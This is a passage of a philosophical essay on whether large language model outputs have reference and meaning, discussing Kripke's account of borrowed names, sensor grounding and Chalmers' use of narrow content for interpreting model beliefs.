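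Inheriting reference may require more than repeating a word. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that, according to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. If so, whether a model inherits reference depends partly on its internal states, because such an intention is the kind of attitude that a thought log should reveal. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models get around the problem of connecting words to things without solving it. On this view, the people who wrote about snow had seen and touched it, and a model inherits whatever connection to snow their words have. The model can lose some of that connection by hallucinating, but it can't add to it.

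Cameras and other sensors would give a model its own connection to the world. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this access would still be indirect, through representations shaped by the model's tasks. Human sight is arguably indirect in the same way, so indirectness alone can't be a decisive objection. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) considers whether reference requires human-like involvement with the world or whether that is only one way to achieve it. It also discusses an account of reference that doesn't require direct causal contact.

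Chalmers accepts that externalism makes interpretation harder but thinks researchers can work around it. They can include facts about the model's surroundings where they know them, and otherwise describe the content more narrowly, for example as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". For many purposes the narrow description is enough. Someone who wants to know why a model warned a user about 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol doesn't need a theory of how "Tylenol" refers to a drug. But narrow content doesn't show whether a belief is true. If a model represents the current prime minister as a woman, an examiner has to know which country and year the representation refers to before calling it a mistake.
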